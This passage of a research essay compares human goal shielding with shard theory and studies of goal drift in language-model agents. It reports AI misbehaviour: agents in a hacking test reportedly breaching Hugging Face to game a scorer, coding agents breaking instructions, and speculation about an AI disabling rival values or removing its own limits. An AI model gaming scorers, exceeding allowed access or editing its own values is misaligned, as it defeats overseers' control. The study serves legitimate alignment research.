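The first two studies could not establish that obsession caused the preference, so the researchers manipulated passion in the third and suppression itself in the fourth. Changing how much people suppressed other goals changed how they evaluated the means. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but suppression more easily explains why people overlook the harm a means does than why they prefer the means because of that harm. If the runner has put her friends out of mind, she may overlook the harm her training does to those friendships. To prefer the programme because it does harm, she would have to notice the harm and take it as a sign that the programme works, as people do with painful tattoos.

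The experiments also suggest that obsession, as measured by the questionnaire, is not a completely fixed trait, since researchers can change a person's passion during a study. In the 2021 paper, Bélanger and colleagues studied 416 environmental activists and gave some of them an experience of personal recognition. This made them less inclined to inhibit goals unrelated to the cause, which in turn reduced their support for radical activism. Recognition of their group did not have the same effect.

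An earlier study in the same paper suggests why personal recognition might matter. Among 238 Republican Party supporters in the United States, obsession predicted support for radical action about three times as strongly in people who often felt humiliated as in people who seldom did. Few participants supported such action at all (the average was 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 7), so the finding depends heavily on a small minority. The study also measured what people said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they would do.

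### What is missing from the rest of life

People may become obsessed with an activity because their psychological needs go unmet elsewhere. In *Obsessive Passion*, Lalande, Vallerand and colleagues (2017) tested this in four studies with 648 people, including musicians and athletes. They drew on a theory that everyone needs to feel free in what they do, capable of doing it and close to other people, and predicted that people whose needs go unmet at work or in life generally will rely too heavily on an activity that meets them.

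In the first study, 116 amateur musicians rated how well their needs were met when they played music and when they were at work. Those whose needs were better met by music scored higher on both harmonious passion (standardised coefficient 0.64) and obsessive passion (0.49). Unmet needs at work predicted only obsessive passion. The other studies found the same pattern for passions including basketball and work, but measured whether people's needs were met in life in general.

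A single survey can't show whether the obsession or the unmet needs came first. A guitarist who stays up practising every night may do badly at work and feel less capable there, so obsession could cause the unmet needs. Some of the studies followed people over time, which helps to establish the order but doesn't rule out other causes. Obsession and unmet needs could also reinforce each other. Neglecting her job would make it less satisfying, and she would then depend on music even more. Such a cycle could keep one goal dominant for years without any single episode of suppression lasting longer than usual.

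Lalande and colleagues did not measure the accessibility of other goals, and their results can be explained without inhibition. If a woman's job gives her nothing she values, her career goals have little to support them, and she will choose music over them even if music does nothing to suppress them. Goal systems theory suggests that suppression may also be involved. If music gives her the sense of competence she would otherwise look for at work, her career has become a substitute for music, and people suppress substitutes more strongly than unrelated goals. The comparison that separates an inhibitory link from disuse would work here too, with words about music in place of "exam".

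Even a lifelong attachment to one goal isn't necessarily a failure of self-control. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that commitment can save mental effort, protect decisions from interference and keep people motivated when rewards are distant. A scientist may need all three to spend ten years on a problem. Her persistence would become a concern if she could not stop once the problem proved impossible. Vallerand and colleagues draw a similar distinction between rigid and flexible persistence.

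The passion research shows most clearly that some people suppress or neglect other goals more than others do, at least while the passion lasts. They resemble Anna in this, although she shields every goal and they may shield only one. A passion that is part of someone's identity may also come to mind many times a day, as Beth's exams do. To find a case like Clara's, researchers would have to test people who had given up the activity, such as athletes a year into retirement, and see whether their other goals were still hard to bring to mind.

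### Dieters surrounded by food

The goals in the passion research suppress their rivals because people care about them so much, but when people diet, the goal they consider more important is often the one that is suppressed. Wolfgang Stroebe, Esther Papies and their colleagues explain this as a conflict between two goals, controlling one's weight and enjoying food. In their account, the sight or smell of tasty food activates the goal of enjoying it, which then suppresses the goal of dieting. Shielding protects whichever goal is active, even if the person would choose a different one on reflection.

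Köpetz's lunchtime experiment is consistent with this, since students were slower to recognise diet words after seeing food words. Each cue's effect could be brief and still keep a dieter from thinking about her diet for most of the day. Suppose one cue suppresses the diet goal for ten minutes. If she meets a cue once an hour, the goal is suppressed for a sixth of the time. If she passes a bakery, café or advertisement every five minutes, the goal stays suppressed. The suppression would look permanent to someone who tested her then, but it would end ten minutes after the last cue.

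Constant cues therefore produce the kind of chronic suppression that Beth has, and changing the surroundings should help. It might help some people less, though, because temptations can also bring the threatened goal to mind. The same bakeries may remind a successful dieter of her diet, and removing those cues would also remove her reminders.

Progress on a diet is also hard to monitor. As Liberman and Dar point out, people lose weight too slowly to see a change from day to day, so a dieter who weighs herself often is likely to be disappointed. A slice of cake gives her pleasure at once. She may turn to food because the diet seems to be getting nowhere, even if she has the diet fully in mind. Counting how often dieters give in can't show whether they do so for this reason or because the goal of dieting has been suppressed.

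### Goal shielding as an explanation in applied research

Researchers in applied fields now use goal shielding to explain behaviour in which one aim seems to crowd out everything else. In *Internal security vs. external options*, Niu, Liu and Niu (2025) suggest that when employees fear for their jobs, keeping the job becomes the focal goal and suppresses ethical considerations, so they might lie or break rules on their employer's behalf.

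Researchers surveyed 273 employees of a Chinese infrastructure company and then 316 people recruited online. Employees who felt more secure in their organisation reported less willingness to behave unethically for it. In the second survey, this was partly because they scored lower on a "bottom-line mentality", which the researchers treat as a sign of goal shielding. The researchers measured this mentality with four statements, such as "I only care about the business", and the scores correlated at 0.63 with willingness to behave unethically.

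Neither survey measured accessibility. Agreeing that only the business matters shows a person's priorities, but someone with those priorities may still think of the ethical rules immediately and decide to ignore them. The surveys do show that insecurity, a narrow focus on results and unethical intentions tend to go together. To attribute this to shielding, the researchers would need to know whether thinking about their jobs made employees slower to recognise words such as "honest" than thinking about something neutral did.

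Joyner, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations*, apply goal shielding to a short period of crisis. They suggest that a suicidal goal may suppress a person's thoughts of seeking help, and that signs or other people nearby may bring those thoughts back to mind. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether this suppression occurs. Their practical suggestion depends on the suppression being reversible within minutes, so it would be temporary rather than chronic.

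## Whether an AI's values could take turns in the same way

Research on chronic suppression has found no clear case like Clara's, in which the suppression outlasts whatever triggered it. In people, hunger, tiredness or a new demand usually brings a neglected goal back to mind eventually. An AI might have no such needs, and might be able to alter itself while one of its values was in control. But before asking whether an AI's values would take turns, we need a reason to think it would have more than one.

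### How training might produce several values

Shard theory offers one reason to think an AI's values could take turns in the same way. A shard is a learned value that becomes active in particular contexts and influences decisions there. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in 2022 to explain how people acquire values (ErisApprentice, 2024, *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*). Its supporters also apply it to AI.

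The theory concerns systems that learn by reinforcement. Developers reward a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable connections, when it does something they want. Each reward changes the connections so that the computations that led to it are more likely to run again in similar situations. *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar reinforces whatever his brain was just doing, such as reaching for a bright red disc. If crying later brings a lollipop into view, the sugar reinforces the crying too, and the two responses join into a longer sequence. A shard is usually a collection of many such responses, and a large one may be able to plan.

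Training should leave a system with many shards, because it gets rewards in many situations. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) imagines a robot that developers reward for approaching diamonds, though he stresses that the details are made up. The robot first learns something like "if a diamond is nearby, move towards it". The developers then put diamonds at the end of mazes, chess games and other tasks, so the diamond shard becomes active almost everywhere. The robot also acquires a shard for winning games, which is active during games, and a weak shard for human approval, which is active near people. It acquires a shard for gaining power too, because power helps with so many tasks.

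Several shards can be active at once. Turner describes them as bidding for plans, meaning that each makes the robot more likely to choose plans that lead to a certain kind of result. If the room contains a diamond and a person, the diamond shard might make the robot more likely to take the diamond, while the approval shard might make it more likely to ask first. "Bidding" is a metaphor, since a shard can be as simple as a circuit that produces a fixed response to a cue.

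There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the theory. Udell thought it would probably turn out to be wrong, and admitted that it doesn't explain well how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older. According to ErisApprentice, the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but it neglects top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less tied to particular situations.

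A contributor to the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thinks shard theory describes fairly well how today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, make decisions. But the theory doesn't rule out that later systems will become maximisers, which pursue a single objective as far as they can. The contributor expects this to happen by default as systems become more intelligent and reflective. If so, an AI's values might take turns only at an early stage of its development.

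### Comparing the two accounts

The table compares shard theory with the research on people. The comparison is an inference from the two bodies of work and is not part of shard theory.

| Part of the process | In people | In shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| What activates a value | Reminders, needs, other people | Specified: situations like those in which rewards strengthened it |
| What suppresses its rivals | Inhibition or stronger competition, especially when commitment is high | Partly specified: rivals may lack their usual cues or lose to stronger bids, but the theory leaves inhibition open |
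| What signals completion | Reaching the goal, and perhaps planning, making progress or giving up | Left open |
| What restores the rivals | Fading inhibition, growing needs, new reminders | Partly specified: a return to their usual context |

The two accounts agree most closely on activation. A picture of a student's father can prompt her to start working, and a diamond can prompt the robot to start moving, because of what the student and the robot have learned.

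They agree less on suppression. A value can be inactive in some contexts without being inhibited there, just as a smoke alarm is silent in clean air though nothing is suppressing it. Suppose the robot's approval shard bids 3 when a person is in the room and 0 when nobody is, while its diamond shard bids 5 whenever the robot sees a diamond. These invented numbers give the following bids for the approval shard.

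| What is in the room | If the shards only compete | If the diamond shard inhibits the approval shard |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond but no person | 0 | 0 |
| A person but no diamond | 3 | 3 |
| A person and a diamond | 3 | 1 |

The robot goes for the diamond in the last row whether or not there is inhibition, so its behaviour can't show whether inhibition occurs. Its indifference to approval when it is alone with a diamond isn't evidence either way. Researchers would have to measure the approval shard with a person present, once with a diamond in the room and once with a neutral object, for the same reason that psychologists use control words. They might do this more directly than psychologists can, by reading activity inside the network, but they would first have to find the shard.

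Shard theory also lacks a clear equivalent of commitment. A shard's influence depends on its training and on the situation, whereas a person can decide on Monday to put the exam first all week and keep to that decision wherever she is. Commitment may be one of the top-down influences that the theory neglects.

The closest thing to shielding in Udell's account is avoiding reminders. He considers a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. Perhaps her other shards keep the drinking shard inactive by steering her away from anything to do with alcohol, until something reminds her of it and the drinking shard takes over. This requires no inhibition, just as the student who leaves her phone in another room doesn't have to suppress the urge to check it. The effect could also last longer than a brief inhibition, because a shard that stays inactive doesn't get the rewards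 that would strengthen it.

The comparison is weakest on completion. The approval shard may become inactive when the person leaves the room, but the robot hasn't achieved anything by being left alone. Turner wants the robot not to settle for a few diamonds, so in his story the developers try to train satisfaction out of the diamond shard. They penalise the robot for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five, which yields more on average (2.5 diamonds). The resulting goal has no stopping signal, like the goals that Liberman and Dar connected with obsessive checking. Developers could instead reward the robot for stopping at ten diamonds, but nothing in shard theory implies that a value will have a limit without such training.

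The theory implies that the rival approval shard becomes active again when someone walks in. It doesn't predict whether the shard would regain its full influence at once or need time to recover, as an inhibited task does.

### Why temporary dominance could be useful

Suppose an AI has two reports to write, each needing four hours, and takes ten minutes to find its place again whenever it switches between them. If it switches every half hour, it will switch 15 times and lose two and a half hours. If it finishes one report first, it will switch once and lose ten minutes. Muraven describes a worse possibility, in which progress on one goal sets back another and the system keeps undoing its own work. He concludes that a system with several goals needs some way to select one and hold back the rest.

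A system with only one goal would avoid the problem, but Muraven thinks it would be less safe. A badly described goal would do more damage if it were the system's only one, because nothing else would limit it. Having to switch between goals would also get the system out of obsessive behaviour. He accepts that a system with many goals would be more easily distracted and less efficient. His main evidence is that having goals take turns works in people, so his argument depends on how closely the AI resembles them.

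Udell hopes for a similar benefit if developers manage to instil some human values in an AI along with many strange ones. If the AI's shards bargained with one another, the human values could influence some of what it did, and he thinks even a small share of the future would be worth a great deal.

*Value drift threat models*, a post from 2023, disputes this. It imagines a highly capable AI with a thousand shards, one of which happens to match human values exactly. The AI acquired all its shards while learning to score well on some measure of helpfulness, so the shards have to fit together in a way that would once have produced high scores. One good shard therefore doesn't make the AI safe. If values take turns, a value that is active only when the AI is talking to people may also have no influence when the AI is alone and deciding how to use a power station.

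### What would end an AI's turn

In Atkinson and Birch's theory, people switch activities because their neglected wishes keep getting stronger. An AI doesn't get hungry while it writes code, and a value it has neglected for a month may be no more pressing than before, so it could keep acting on its current value indefinitely. Muraven similarly warns that a system without fatigue may pursue its goals to excess.

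An AI's circumstances can still change. If people assign its tasks, one value may become inactive when a task ends and another may become active when the next begins. People then provide the release that hunger and tiredness provide for the student. An AI that chose its own tasks might not get this release, because it could keep choosing situations that suited the value already active, much as the drinker avoids bars.

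Designers could add a substitute for satiation, such as a time limit on each goal, or build in the fatigue that Muraven recommends. But an AI with access to its own settings might remove the limit, whereas a person can't decide to stop getting tired. The AI would be most likely to remove the limit when it was about to take effect, because it would then interfere most with the value in control.

### Changes that outlast a turn

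People pursuing one goal also do things they can't take back. The student could drop out of university in a week when she cared only about her friends. But she couldn't delete her wish to do well, and it might lead her to enrol again. An AI might be able to remove such a wish from itself. Turner includes this among the dangers his robot would face once it understood itself. Some shards might suddenly favour plans to modify the robot so that they had more influence relative to the others, which he calls an "internal coup".

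The balance can also shift gradually. Udell describes someone who turns down an offer from a prestigious law school because she thinks it would reward her egoistic streak, strengthening that streak and weakening the influence of her other values. An AI that chose which experiences it learned from could shift its own balance in the same way, by repeatedly choosing those that rewarded its dominant value.

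Even a small risk matters if the AI runs it often. Suppose that each time one value takes control, there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI permanently disables a particular rival, and that each episode is independent of the others. The rival survives one episode with probability 0.99 and 100 episodes with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance that the AI has disabled it by then is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

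The chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th episode. The next table shows how the chance depends on the risk per episode and the number of episodes.

| Risk per episode | After 10 episodes | After 100 episodes | After 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 per cent | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The 1 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure for any system. The assumption that episodes are independent matters just as much. Suppose instead that one AI in a hundred always disables the rival in its first episode and the other 99 never do. The risk would still be 1 per cent in the first episode, but it would not rise even after a thousand episodes. Testing many copies of an AI for a single episode each would not distinguish the two cases, so developers would have to watch the same copies over many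 episodes.

peligrietzer, in *peligrietzer's shortform*, gives a reason to expect a low risk from the gradual route. Imagine that someone tries ketamine before studying maths and enjoys it. One reward creates only a weak shard for doing it again. The same experience also teaches her what the habit would lead to, and if her established values oppose that, the new shard is too weak to win. So an agent can try new things without its values changing much each time. This makes it implausible that one ordinary episode of learning would wipe out a well-established rival. It is less reassuring if the rival is silent during a long series of episodes, because then it can't oppose the small changes as they add up. It also doesn't apply to an AI that can edit itself directly.

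Muraven offers another reason for optimism. In the kind of system he proposes, all behaviour develops from the interaction of a few basic goals, so he expects that the whole system would fail if any one of them were removed after training. A system that understood this would have good reason to leave its rival goals alone. He presents no test of the claim, though, and an AI might leave a rival goal intact but prevent it from affecting decisions.

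The risk is much lower if someone can repair the damage. Suppose the AI still disables the rival in 1 per cent of episodes, but a disabled rival has a 50 per cent chance of being restored in each later episode. In the long run, the rival will be disabled about 2 per cent of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.51). Without repair, the AI will almost certainly eventually disable it permanently. Temporary control is therefore safe for the rival only if its effects can be undone, or if the risk per episode is tiny or falls quickly as episodes accumulate.

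Repair also has to cover what the AI has done outside itself. Turner mentions "tripwires" that would return the robot to a saved earlier version if its values changed too much. Restoring an old version would bring back a disabled value, but not files the AI had deleted or money it had spent. In Turner's story, the robot installs the tripwires mainly to protect its interest in diamonds. They could therefore also keep a rival value suppressed by reversing its recovery.

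### Whether values could agree on limits

If an AI's values could foresee being suppressed, they might agree beforehand on what each may do when its turn comes. This reply is based on Udell, who models large shards as negotiators that can block a plan while they still have enough influence. For example, the applicant's other values lead her to turn down law school before her egoism becomes too strong. Udell also suggests that shards may look for a common policy that each would follow when active because all of them gain from it. An AI's shards could adopt the policy that no shard, while active, may lead the AI to disable another.

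The agreement would have to include the values that need protecting. A simple shard that only responds to a cue can't foresee anything, and Udell expects more capable shards to work around it when their aims conflict. A capable shard might be inactive when the agreement is made. Turner imagines his robot's shards reaching a "values handshake". They notice, for example, that the robot sometimes misses a chance to acquire 100 diamonds because it stops to look at a nearby one, which it could have done after collecting the 100. A more consistent policy benefits all the shards involved. But only active shards take part, so if the robot worked this out while alone, its approval shard could be left out. Turner lists as an open question how to stop other shards from removing the one the developers care about.

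The agreement also has to cover the right cases. Udell says that the common policy is undetermined in situations where none of the shards has a preference. An AI's first opportunity to edit its own values may be such a situation, because nothing like it came up in training. An agreement about how to divide the working day might not cover it.

It is also unclear why a value would keep to the agreement once it was in control. People who bargain repeatedly often keep their word because the other side could retaliate later, but a value that the AI has permanently disabled can't retaliate. Some other safeguard would have to deter a breach. Suppose two values each control the AI half the time under the agreement. If one of them breaks it, that value gains control all the time if it succeeds and loses control for good if a safeguard catches the attempt. If the chance of being caught is q, breaking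 the agreement gives the value control for an average of 1 − q of the time, so keeping to the agreement gives it more control only if q is above 50 per cent.

The required q depends on what each value gets from the agreement. If the two can often compromise, so that the agreement is worth as much to each as controlling the AI 80 per cent of the time, q need only exceed 20 per cent. If the agreement is worth only 10 per cent to a minor value, q would have to exceed 90 per cent. Minor values are the hardest to deter, although they have the fewest opportunities. This calculation is an illustration that does not come from Udell, and it treats values as far more calculating than most shards are likely to be.

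Negotiation fails for his drinker. When she is sober, her other values keep her away from bars, but they don't restrain her once a drink is in front of her. Giving her bank card to a friend might work better, because that limit would hold whichever value was active. Muraven allows for a similar limit in an artificial system, where the part that resolves conflicts could have a rule that overrides every goal. Such a rule can protect an inactive value only if the AI can't change the rule while another value is active.

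Foresight can also work against a minor value. The applicant protects most of her values by avoiding experiences that would strengthen her egoism. A group of shards could do the same to a value that people wanted the AI to keep, for instance by agreeing to avoid every situation in which someone might object to the AI's plans. The excluded value would stay suppressed for as long as the shards kept to the agreement.

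In Turner's story, the handshake also ends the turn-taking, because the robot's shards merge into one stable set of preferences that is active everywhere. A value that was inactive at that moment would have no later turn in which to recover. Developers could reduce this danger by preventing the AI from changing its own values at all, but then the developers' controls would protect those values, rather than any agreement among them.

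## What AI agents do when their goals conflict

Nobody has built Turner's diamond robot, but researchers have studied simpler AI systems with conflicting goals. They can tell from a system's behaviour whether one goal won and whether its rival later regained control, but they have to look inside the system to detect whether the winning goal suppressed its rival while it was in control.

### A maze network with two goals

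*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) examined a neural network that finds cheese in computer-generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy: from the cheese to the corner, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. The further away the cheese was by any of these measures, the less likely the network was to go there. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number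 of steps, which can be much larger because of walls. Nearby cheese therefore seems to activate the goal of reaching it, as shard theory would predict. But predictions from the three distances were only 11 percentage points more accurate than always guessing "cheese", so many of the choices remain unexplained.

About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the maze like a map. Eleven of these maps marked where the cheese was. To check that the network used them, the researchers replaced these eleven maps with the ones the network produced in a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage often sent the network to the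 matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

The researchers also recorded how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity, then subtracted that change while the network ran. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese and often behaved as if there were none. Adding the change a second time had no effect. By contrast, they could strengthen the corner's pull but not weaken it. When they weakened the cheese goal and strengthened the corner goal together, each change still had its usual effect.

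These experiments show which goal the network pursued and how to change that, but not that pursuing one goal suppressed the other, because the researchers turned the cheese goal down themselves. Their map swap could test for suppression. Suppose the network goes to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in another, with the cheese in the same place in both. If the corner goal had weakened the cheese maps in the second maze, replacing them with the maps from the first should make the network turn towards the cheese. The 11 per cent figure shows that the maps carry some information besides the position of the cheese, but that could be anything about the layout of the maze.

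### Agents under pressure to change goals

Language models can work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then came under pressure from news stories and emails to pursue a conflicting goal, such as maximising profit, but was never told to switch. The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without this pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its available money into low-emission companies in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

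All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Drift was much lower when the instructions said the stated goal was the only one and the agent should completely ignore the other.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing release. The agents' lasting goal was to cut emissions, but they first had to pursue profit until the fund met a target, then notice that it had and go back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. Claude 3.5 Haiku went back to buying shares in low-emission companies but, after longer profit phases, kept more of the shares it should have sold.

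Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result is good evidence that an agent can return to a goal once another is complete, at least when the instructions say when to switch. The other models kept partly pursuing profit after the emissions goal should have taken priority. This looks like lock-in, but inhibition is not the best explanation. When Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agents had done in the profit phase with meaningless sentences, the agents still drifted, even though there was no earlier pursuit of profit to inhibit the emissions goal. They drifted more when there were more of these sentences, and much less when there was a single filler message of the same length. The researchers tentatively conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier responses.

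The researchers also asked agents to state their goal at the end of runs that combined the switch with pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that matched the pressure, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. This result resembles the experiments in which people listed fewer alternative goals after seeing a name linked to the focal goal. GPT-4o mini may have had trouble retrieving its lasting goal, but it could also have inferred a goal from its recent purchases, and it could still read its original instructions.

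Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The models that drifted had only read a record of another agent pursuing the wrong goal, which again suggests that they were continuing a pattern.

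In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then Menon and colleagues rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions its goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. The researchers had not announced the change, so the models that continued may have missed it.

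The setting also affects how much models drift. In a simulated emergency department, Qwen3-235B was the only model that still drifted noticeably after taking over from an agent under pressure. Developers have since released newer models, so these comparisons between conditions are more useful than any one model's score.

An agent can also lose a goal without suppressing it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that do long tasks, warns that when agents compress the record of their work to save space, as they often do, they can silently erase parts of it. If the instruction to cut emissions disappears this way, finishing the profit task won't bring it back. The survey also describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that fell into a loop and rarely recovered. An agent that repeats itself may no longer be pursuing any goal, so these runs may not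 be lock-in, even though they look like it.

### Instructions that conflict with other values

The fund's agents had to choose between two goals that the researchers had written for them. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) instead set an instruction against values that models may have acquired in training. Three coding agents each worked through 12 programming tasks in random order. In one version, the instructions told them to pass on users' records without anonymizing them, while comments in the code argued for privacy. In another, the instructions required anonymity, while the comments argued that full records were more useful.

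GPT-5 mini never broke the instruction to pass on full records when there were no comments, but it nearly always broke it when the comments argued for privacy. It almost never broke the opposite instruction, to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse, giving up privacy when the comments argued for usefulness. When speed conflicted with security, GPT-5 mini broke its instruction to favour speed more often as the tasks went on, and by the ninth task it was doing so in every run. Haiku never broke that instruction. The tasks came in random order, so the increase can't be due to harder conflicts in the later ones.

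The asymmetry suggests that some values have more influence than others on these models. However, some comments not only reminded the agents of a value but also claimed that auditors had found a serious breach of the law. An agent that believed this had a new reason to disobey, even if it gave its instructions as much weight as before. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no agreed way to tell goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence. The comments also stayed in place to the end, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have gone back to following their instructions once they were removed. Removing them after the sixth task would test this.

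In July 2026, a task objective outweighed limits on how AI agents should pursue it. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents developed a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, as summarised in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The incident can't show that the objective inhibited the limits, because the limits could have been fully active and still been outweighed, and nobody measured how active they were before, during or after the attack.

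### Choosing between two stated values

Many researchers study value conflicts by describing a dilemma and asking a model to choose. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports 366,120 such choices by eight models. Each dilemma came in five variants, and the models gave the same answer to all five in 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of cases. Five coin flips would all match about 6 per cent of the time. If every variant had the same independent chance of changing a model's usual answer, that chance would be between 7 and 11 per cent, depending on the model. The paper also reports that at least three of the five answers always agreed, which is unavoidable with only two options.

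The models were most consistent when the values were very different, such as pleasure and concern for everyone's welfare, and least consistent when they were similar, such as security and concern for everyone's welfare. In people, shielding most strongly suppresses goals that serve the same purpose as the one being pursued. If models also suppressed the closest rival most strongly, we might expect them to choose consistently between similar values. Instead, they seem to give similar values nearly equal weight, so a small change of wording is enough to change their choice.

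Context also changes the answers, though often only slightly. The models in *Are We Aligned?* (2025) consistently put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, but were a little less inclined to put it ahead of transparency in banking than elsewhere. Between fairness and privacy, the Gemini Flash models and Phi-4 showed no clear preference in more than half of their responses.

The priorities a model shows also depend on how researchers ask about them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire about values with their choices in concrete conflicts. In the concrete conflicts, the models tended to give less weight to broad social values and more to practical and personal ones. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested whether models choose the same action once the prompt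 names the value behind each option. Larger models and models with more training to behave as people want were usually more consistent.

These differences could mean that different values become active in different contexts, as shard theory proposes, or that the models' preferences are so weak that almost any change can shift them. If context activates a value, a banking dilemma should shift the choice in the same direction however the researchers word it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) could help separate these explanations because it keeps the conflict the same and changes only how the model responds, from a one-word answer to a long task with tools.

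Even if a model's choice were perfectly stable, it would show only which value the model favored. A single question can't show whether pursuing one value suppresses the other, or whether the other later returns, because the model doesn't pursue either value over time.

### Looking for the rival inside the model

Researchers can look inside many language models, and some have measured goals or values there directly. In *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026) had a small model advise two clients with opposite aims in one conversation. For example, one client might want cash available at short notice while the other wants long-term growth. In 22 per cent of the decisions that the model got right when it served a client alone, it departed from that client's aim when both clients were in the conversation.

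The model stores the results of processing earlier text, so Gupta and colleagues could blank out the stored goal of the client the model wasn't serving. Doing this in the middle layers roughly doubled the odds that the model would favour the current client's option over the other client's. Blanking out the same number of words unrelated to the goal had a smaller effect. Blanking out the current client's goal shifted decisions towards the other client's option.

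So the rival goal still influenced decisions while the model served someone else. That rules out complete suppression but not partial suppression, because the goal might have had more influence if the model had been serving neither client, which the researchers did not test.

*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which researchers disabled the parts of a model most closely tied to one value, such as harmlessness, and measured its performance on another, such as honesty. Performance usually fell more than when they disabled unrelated parts. If the two values mainly inhibited each other, disabling one should have improved performance on the other. But some parts serve both values, so damage to those parts could have hidden an improvement.

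Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, can often predict which value will win before a model starts writing. They calculate a "priority margin" from the model's internal activity by subtracting one value's score from the other's. In tests on three models, the margin ranked a response that broke a stated priority above one that followed it 79 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 70 per cent for a program that used only the text. Changing the activity also changed the models' responses, so the margin is not just a by-product of the wording.

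However, we can't tell from the margin whether the losing value fell or the winning value rose. In the simplest version of the method, each value's score is a fixed multiple of one number, z. Suppose the multiple is 1.5 for helpfulness and −1.5 for privacy, so the margin is 3z. If z rises from 1 to 2, privacy's score falls from −1.5 to −3, which looks like suppression. If we add 3 to both multiples, the margin is still 3z, but privacy's score now rises from 1.5 to 3. Che and Wu make the multiples add up to zero only by convention, so a value has no baseline to fall below.

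A score can also drop when nothing has acted on the rival. *Simulated Adoption* (2026) proposes this for models that meet a false statement contradicting something they had learned. A language model repeatedly rescales its activity to a standard size. If the false statement adds strong activity of its own, the rescaling shrinks everything else, including support for the correct answer:

New score ≈ old score ÷ √(1 + r²)

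Here r is the size of the added activity relative to the activity already there. If the two are equal, the correct answer's score falls by about 29 per cent. The paper calls this competitive dilution and applies it to facts, but the same could happen to values. A rival value would then fall below its baseline even though nothing specifically inhibited it.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, come closest to tracking a goal from start to finish. They had a coding model write programs in several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its items. They could usually identify the next step from the model's internal activity before the model wrote the first word of that step. When they copied that activity into the model as it worked on a program in another language, it carried out the same step there. The signal stayed recognisable while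 the model worked on the step and faded towards the end. The researchers compare this fading to the way people's intentions become less active once carried out.

The steps follow one another and all serve the same program, so they are not rivals, and a fading signal for a finished step is not evidence of what happens to a goal not yet pursued. The mechanism that Sen Sharma and colleagues propose is more relevant. They argue that the model keeps working out its goal afresh by rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has written so far, rather than holding the goal in mind as a person would. If they are right, an agent returns to a neglected goal by reading about it again, without having to wait for suppression to wear off.

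### A test for inhibition

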